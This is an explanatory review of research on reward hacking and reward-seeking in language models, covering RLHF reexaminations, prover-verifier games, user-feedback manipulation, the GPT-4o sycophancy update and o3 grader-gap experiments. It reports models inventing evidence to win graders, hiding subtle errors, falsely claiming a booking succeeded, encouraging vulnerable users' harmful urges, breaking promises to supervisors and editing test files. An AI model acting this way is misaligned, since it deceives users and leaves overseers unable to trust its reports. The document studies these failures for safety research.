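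Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). One was that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss leaving out the story.

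The policy didn't get the whole story either, because the stories average about 5,000 tokens and the code cut the text to fit a limit of about 480. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions. For about 86% to 88% of the questions, GPT-4o judged that the shortened version didn't contain enough to determine the right answer. When they repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

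According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that these limits were part of the design, because real human evaluation also involves shortened texts and limited information. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier study of the same task hadn't seen the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids for checking an argument and that the original paper never presented the limits as a design choice.

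The reply is reasonable when applied to the reward model. A story of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and the raters had three minutes. They could look up a quotation, but they must often have judged the argument without knowing most of the story. Withholding the story from the policy is harder to defend. Human raters are normally short of time, but a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the policy the text it was being asked about.

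Chandna and colleagues then reran one setting, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment, but now it rose from 49% to 72%. The reward rose too, so the hacking had disappeared.

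They also tried the new set-up with the story missing and shortened again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for most of the improvement. But the hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, didn't return. They attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text in their summary, but this run doesn't support that. The newer model, the reasoning step or some smaller change must have helped prevent it, and they didn't test these separately.

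They did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming task. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The length limit might have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for why people found the programs hard to read.

The reexamination is strong evidence against treating the reading results as typical of ordinary RLHF, and so against using them to estimate how often developers accidentally train models to mislead people. But the results themselves still stand. After the policies learned to satisfy graders that couldn't check the facts, many more people than before failed to catch their wrong answers.

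### Why a grader without the facts rewards plausibility

Suppose a question asks whether Anna or Ben stole a letter, and the grader sees only the question and the policy's argument, not the story. The policy blames Ben and invents a line of dialogue as proof. The grader gives that argument the same score whether Ben or Anna is guilty in the story. If Ben is guilty in 50 of 100 stories, a policy that always blames him is right half the time, the same as guessing, but the invented dialogue can raise its score in all 100.

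The developer wants a score that reflects

P(correct | question, argument, story)

but the best that this grader can estimate is

P(correct | question, argument)

A grader that hasn't seen the story judges an argument by how often similar-looking arguments have turned out to be right. If correct arguments usually came with quotations, the grader will reward quotations, and the policy can supply them without reading anything. A person who hadn't seen the story would have the same problem, however careful or intelligent.

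Whether this is label error or grader error depends on which people the reward model is compared with. Raters who couldn't see the story would make the same mistake as the reward model, which would make it label error. It would be grader error if the raters had the story and a spare hour, because they would catch the invention. Wen and colleagues' raters were somewhere between these two groups.

A grader can also fail to use information it has. The judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* saw each math problem in full, and the main one, Qwen3-4B, could solve 93% of the problems itself. The policy began as the same model but had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. The judge accepted 72% of the policy's answers before training and 94% afterward, though accuracy hadn't improved.

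Telling this judge to recompute each answer didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge was evidently able to reject nearly all the wrong answers, but reading a plausible solution first kept it from using that ability. This method works only if the judge's own answers are reliable. In a coding test, it made a smaller judge slightly worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

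There is also a limit on how far such a judge can overrate a policy. If a is the policy's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore be overrated by at most 80 points, and the measured gap was about 74. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. This fits what Chandna and colleagues found after they restored the story, because a policy that can learn to answer correctly has fewer wrong answers to make convincing.

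### Solutions trained to convince a small verifier

No people took part in that study, but OpenAI researchers had already tested human raters on math solutions that a policy had learned to write for an AI grader. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) observes that rewarding only correct answers can make solutions unreadable. The policy, a GPT-4-family model, learned to solve each grade-school problem several ways in one answer, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the result was right. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the policy's training.

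To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained the policy against a much smaller model, the verifier. The verifier in their main experiment had about a thousandth of the policy's computing power behind it. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the Bradley–Terry formula and examples from earlier rounds.
2. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
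3. The verifier scores the solutions. Those that score no higher than the group's average get a reward of −1.
4. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference as its reward if it suits the policy's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Correct solutions suit the helpful role and wrong ones suit the sneaky role.

For example, if the average score is 1.0 and a solution scores 2.5, the reward in the helpful role is +1.5 if the solution is correct and −1.5 if it's wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed. The next round's verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the wrong ones that the previous verifier scored highly.

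The wrong solutions changed as the verifier improved. In an early round, one problem asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade remain after Alex sells 60% of them. A wrong solution that the verifier scored highly discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculated about the families of women who sell it. A later problem asked how much each of two roommates would pay if they split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The wrong solution was clear and orderly, but it gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons they had to buy from three to four, and each roommate's share from $75 to $100.

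Few people would accept the lemonade solution, but many could miss the paint error if they had 45 seconds and no calculator. This is the shift from quirks to persuasion expected from the tax example.

The human evidence for this shift is weak, though. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each sneaky solution, and their accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline. They may also have learned from practice, but that would normally have made them more accurate. The researchers call the study potentially flawed.

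There is better evidence that helpful solutions became easier to check. In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of correct and wrong solutions in a random order, with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful policy's solutions from later training rounds more accurately and quickly. By the end of training, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and it solved many more problems.

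Kirchner and colleagues also trained a policy on the verifier's score alone, with no reward for being right or wrong. Of their setups, this is the closest to ordinary training against a reward model. In each round they trained the policy until its accuracy fell below 20%, so it was certainly exploiting the verifier. But people's accuracy in judging its solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds. Those judgments came from the same small pilot, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the clearest sign of transfer to people comes from a policy instructed to hide a subtle flaw, and we can't assume that a policy would learn to do this without such instructions.

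The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, the policy produced degenerate text. In one solution, it repeatedly offered to define "useful concepts" and then added 300 and 190 to get 385. A verifier as large as the policy didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers suggest that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

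Making solutions readable lowered accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that Kirchner and colleagues' policy scored about 60% on the math benchmark, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

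In Kim and Lee's tests, the solver got 57.0% of problems right before translation and 56.9% after. A single model they trained the older way got 22.3%. They ran no human experiments, so it isn't known whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. This matters most for the 43% of solutions that are wrong. During training, the translator loses reward when it makes a wrong answer convincing to the verifier, but people might still find the tidier version more persuasive than the original.

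### When people and AI judges prefer the same policy

An AI judge's preference for a trained policy isn't always a sign of exploitation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a policy trained with a reward pipeline that used prompted language models. In a small blind check, people and four AI judges compared the policy's answers with the original model's.

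| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

People called far more comparisons a tie than the AI judges did. When people had a preference, they chose the trained policy about 85% of the time, compared with about 83% for the judges. If the policy had gained its advantage through tricks that work only on language models, people who had a preference should have chosen it much less often than the judges did.

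However, the raters weren't experts, and the researchers describe the check as a diagnostic rather than a definitive evaluation. Because it relies on human approval, it also can't rule out persuasive wrong answers like those Wen and colleagues found.

### Why users' approval differs from paid ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people. They say this has already happened in a commercial product, but they attribute it to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the ratings of paid annotators.

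A paid annotator usually compares two answers to a prompt that someone else wrote. A user gives a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often without seeing an alternative, and the reply may concern the user's own beliefs or plans. These clicks cost a company nothing and reflect what its customers want, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists several ways they can mislead. People may reward agreement with their own views, especially when rating as users. They may rate advice before it has had time to go wrong. They may not see what the model did on their behalf, and a few may deliberately reward harmful behavior.

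The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on clicks from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, and only some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when those users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background information. It encouraged their urges and continued to give everyone else sensible advice.

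A small minority of users can have this effect if the model can identify them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, encouraging everyone earns an average of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. If the prompt reveals who is vulnerable, the model can encourage only those users, earning +1 from each and avoiding the penalty from everyone else. Using paid annotators would mostly prevent this, because the person rating a vulnerable user's conversation usually wouldn't share that vulnerability.

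Language models played all the users, so the experiment itself shows a policy exploiting AI graders that stand in for people. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulated reactions are plausible for at least a minority of real users. They also found that filtering out harmful conversations with an AI judge before training helped in some scenarios but led the model to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't flag the manipulative models.

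*RLHS* (2025) used human participants to compare a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that takes simulated later outcomes into account. In a marketplace setting, people's satisfaction with the first model dropped sharply once they learned how their choices had turned out. They then gave it an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.71 for the second model. An annotator who rates a reply on the spot doesn't know the outcome either, so paying people for ratings doesn't solve this problem by itself.

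### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case from a commercial product. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' clicks, which OpenAI says was one of the changes that weakened the main signal.

A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 0.4 points lower on clicks. With a weight of 0.25 on clicks, the candid reply still leads by 0.1. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training pushes the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. OpenAI also says that changes to the model's memory and training data may have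 contributed, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned clicks into a reward. Users can't click on replies that exist only inside a training run, so the score presumably came from a model that predicted what users would like. If so, the policy was exploiting a learned grader, and the exploit also worked on the users who tried the update before its release. Those users liked the update, which is evidence that the grader had picked up a real human weakness rather than a quirk of its own.

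*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and as a result the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time with each new model before release, had been less impressed than the users, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the reason, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. Its other tests generally looked good, so OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and the users' approval. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release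 over concerns about a model's behavior even when the users who try it respond well.

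## Does training teach a model to please people or to please the grader?

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update explains why flattery scored well, but the model could have learned to flatter in two ways, and users would have seen the same replies either way. Training may have given it an agreeable manner that it used with everyone, or taught it to work out what would earn a high score and then produce that.

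A model that flatters to get a high score would stop if it learned that its grader penalized flattery, but a model that flatters out of habit would continue. (As with AI judges, a "belief" about the grader need only be information that changes what the model does.) The counseling model's "Okay" and OpenAI's goblins look like habits, because neither requires the model to represent a grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In its post on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other. A coding task can produce all four combinations of the two.

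| | Exploits a flaw in the score | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Marks hard tests as "skip" because training reinforced doing so | Writes correct code because training reinforced doing so |
| Reward-seeking | Works out which tests will run and writes code that passes only those | Writes correct code because it expects the grader to check |

Gaming in the strict sense, where the policy targets the grader, happens only in the bottom left. The policy in the bottom right behaves well for now, but that depends on its prediction of what the grader will reward.

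### How a habit spreads without a target

A habit can spread even if the reward has nothing to do with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the factor by which a round of training multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have a higher w.

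Suppose half of a policy's answers are good and half are poor, and one round of training multiplies the probability of each good answer by w = 1.2 and each poor one by w = 0.8. If 30% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones mention an animal, 20% of all answers do. The average w is 1, and the covariance between w and mentioning an animal is 0.02, so the share rises to 22% after the round, even though mentioning an animal was not part of the grading.

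The paper's first experiment used a simple artificial policy and a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it accompanied good answers and less common when it accompanied poor ones. This is consistent with the rubric experiment, where policies exploited a planted bias sooner when the favored feature had accompanied good work. A trait that never appears in any answer can't spread, however well it would score. Likewise, a model has to reason about the grader occasionally before training can reinforce that reasoning.

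### Teaching copies of a model opposite facts

Højmark's team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They studied four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints were copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers trained each copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that presented a preference as fact. The documents described only what someone preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the set-up. In one such trial, a model reasoned that it should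 side with users because graders would reward that.

They chose matters of coding style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression (a comprehension) or with an explicit loop. The documents attributed opposite preferences to two parties. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded comprehensions and users preferred loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Højmark and colleagues then compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

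grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that writes comprehensions out of habit would have a gap near zero.

The second party is necessary because a model may apply one party's preference to another. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Likewise, a model that learns only that the grader favors comprehensions might use them because it infers that users like them too.

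The main results are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages. A rate that starts at 95% can't rise by more than 5 percentage points, which would make a strong effect look small. In log-odds, a rise from 95% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 84%.

The researchers formed every possible pair from four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that served as a control. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs, three style choices and two directions.

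### What changed over o3's training

On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. In pairs without a grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little. So more reinforcement learning didn't make the model more responsive to authorities in general. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises, and the researchers don't know why.

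In one test of honesty, the model needs an editing tool to finish its work, but can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
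|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

Before it learned from any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so teaching it that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the deception. The early checkpoint became more honest with both sets of documents, perhaps because they all discussed honesty at length. The late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on who wanted honesty. The researchers found a similar contrast in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

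In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. The percentages are better evidence because they don't depend on whether the model's written reasoning shows why it acted.

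A later checkpoint might have better recall of the documents, which would enlarge any preference it already had for the grader. The flat results for the other pairs don't rule this out, since those pairs showed little preference to enlarge. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three evaluations, its results slightly favored the grader over users, even for the version trained to please users. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three. A positive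 gap for the grader is therefore weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training.

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. The average gap in favor of the grader's preference for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models now followed a grader's preference for comprehensions.

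### How far the o3 result reaches

These checkpoints had no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that people used. The result also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had taught the models these preferences, and the models didn't always recall them while working. Retraining a model on invented documents could change it in ways the researchers didn't intend. They assumed that it hadn't, and their tests on deliberately trained models gave some support for this, but they didn't broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated tasks.

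*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It probably had much less of this training than o3, so the two results may be compatible, but training against programs that check answers evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

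There is other evidence that models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than awareness alone because it suggests the model used the representation to earn its score. OpenAI's post still classes both findings as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

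### A model built to please reward models

Anthropic had already built a model with reward-seeking as its known objective. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate didn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor.

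They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that attributed these biases to real reward models, often citing a fictional Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, using example answers followed by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model with those 47. They excluded the other five from this second stage by removing any example where one of them could have applied.

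After the second stage, the model exploited the five held-out biases too. It had exploited them no more often after reading the documents in the first stage than before. When the researchers skipped the documents and did only the second stage, the model exploited these biases much less. The model needed the documents to learn what reward models supposedly liked, and the later training to start acting on that knowledge.

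A second test used biases that appeared in neither stage. The researchers gave the model several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favor code blocks, and then asked about a different article on solar panels. The model put the panels' efficiency figures in an unnecessary code block. To check whether the model would follow any bias it read about, the researchers also used articles that attributed biases to others, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The trained model followed the biases attributed to reward models more often than those attributed to others. This difference had been close to zero before the second stage.

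The biases in this experiment are grader errors by design, because people asking for hummus don't want chocolate in it. The model could exploit them without misunderstanding what people wanted, since its documents described the scores as mistakes.

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it had been trained. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three traced its odd behavior to the documents about reward models, one of them in 90 minutes. The fourth could only send the model prompts. After more than 70 hours of combined work, it had noticed several oddities but not what connected them. Without the data, this team couldn't rule out that training had taught the model each quirk separately. Separate habits and a single objective can be very hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone, particularly when, as here, researchers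 have trained the model to hide the objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025). They replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, using pairs of answers in which one exploited many of the biases and the other exploited few. The new model also exploited the five held-out biases. A version trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers exploited the held-out biases less than before, but a flaw in how the researchers filtered the examples may explain that.

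The replication was much weaker for biases described in news articles. Llama followed the supposed preferences of reward models only slightly more often than those of other parties, and the difference could be chance. For the original Haiku model, the same difference had grown by 11 points over training. Llama may have learned a narrower objective, such as exploiting the biases in the fictional Oxford study, without learning to please reward models in general.

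Sheshadri and colleagues also found one component of Llama's internal activity that became active both when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that the quirks share a mechanism. But the same component also responds to ordinary text about chemistry and technology, so it doesn't specifically represent what reward models like.

These experiments show that a language model can learn to pursue a grader's approval, even by exploiting flaws it was never rewarded for exploiting. They can't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied a list of flaws and rewarded the model for exploiting nearly all of them. In the replication, they also produced many of the training answers by instructing the model to maximize its reward model score. In ordinary training, a model gets no such instruction and has to discover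 most of its grader's flaws by trial and error. Højmark and colleagues' study is more informative about accidental reward-seeking because nobody set out to make o3 follow its grader, but a single run can't provide a rate either.

### Why varied training may favor a general strategy

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

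A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model gets 20 rounds of training, and a strategy's odds relative to ordinary answers double in each round it earns reward. A trick that works in only one environment starts at odds of 1 to 100. Reasoning about what the grader will reward, which works in every environment, starts at 1 to 10,000.

| Training | Odds of a local trick afterward | Odds of reasoning about the grader afterward |
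|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds in one environment | About 10,000 to 1 | About 100 to 1 |
| One round in each of 20 environments, each with its own trick | 1 to 50 | About 100 to 1 |

In a single environment, the trick remains 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Across 20 environments, reasoning about the grader gets 20 rounds of reinforcement, while each trick gets only one. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

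The example leaves out that a model can also succeed across environments by doing each task as its designers intended. This behavior usually starts out far more common than reasoning about the grader, and varied training alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than the intended behavior, or where thinking about the grader helps a model work out what the task requires. Better graders should therefore reduce the pressure toward reward-seeking, even if training remains just as varied.

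The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because the researchers compared earlier and later checkpoints from one run. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few environments and others on many, and then measure the grader gap in each copy.

### Does the policy distinguish people from programs?

A policy that learns the general strategy of finding out what its grader rewards may use that strategy on any kind of grader. It might flatter a person, praise itself to an AI judge and write special cases for a test program, all to get a high score. Højmark and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. The distinction between gaming people and gaming a program would then describe where the signal comes from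 rather than the policy itself.

The Redwood models provide some support. They learned to cheat on unit tests, which don't score style, and afterward they more closely followed the coding style that documents said a grader rewarded. What they had learned therefore applied beyond test files. However, the grader in the documents was also an automated one that scored code, so the experiment doesn't show that the tendency would extend to a human rater.

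Other results suggest that policies do treat people and automated graders differently. Marks and colleagues' model followed the supposed biases of reward models more than those of mathematicians or reviewers. The late o3 checkpoints favored an automated grader over the model's users. A policy that tried to please whoever might be judging it would have been less likely to make these distinctions.

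But none of those people assigned the reward. The models may have distinguished graders from everyone else without distinguishing human graders from software. Researchers could test this by using Højmark and colleagues' method with documents about two graders with opposite preferences, a panel of paid raters and a program. If the model followed whichever grader it believed was scoring the current task, it would be treating people and programs alike. If it kept following the program's preferences even on tasks that people score, it would be treating them differently.

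Models may also learn different goals from training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that caring about reward in particular is only one of several similarly plausible motivations, and that the others carry different risks. For example, one model might try to get a high score recorded, while another tries to give answers that its grader sincerely approves of. If the grader is a person who can be persuaded, either model could succeed by persuading them. If the grader is a test program, the first model could tamper with the stored score, but the second would have nobody's approval to seek.

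Even a policy with one general aim has to learn how human graders differ from programs. Exploiting a hurried rater requires knowledge of what the rater won't check, while exploiting a test program requires knowledge of which inputs it will run. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to vary by setting. A model may rely on habits that please users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training.

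None of this changes how to classify an exploit's effect on the score. If raters would have chosen the flattering reply, its extra score is label error, whether the model flattered out of habit or because it predicted what raters would choose. But the model's objective affects what happens after developers correct a grader that favored flattery and tell the model about the change. A model that flatters out of habit will keep doing so until further training removes the habit. A reward-seeking model may stop at once, but might start again wherever it believes the old grader, or no grader, is in use.
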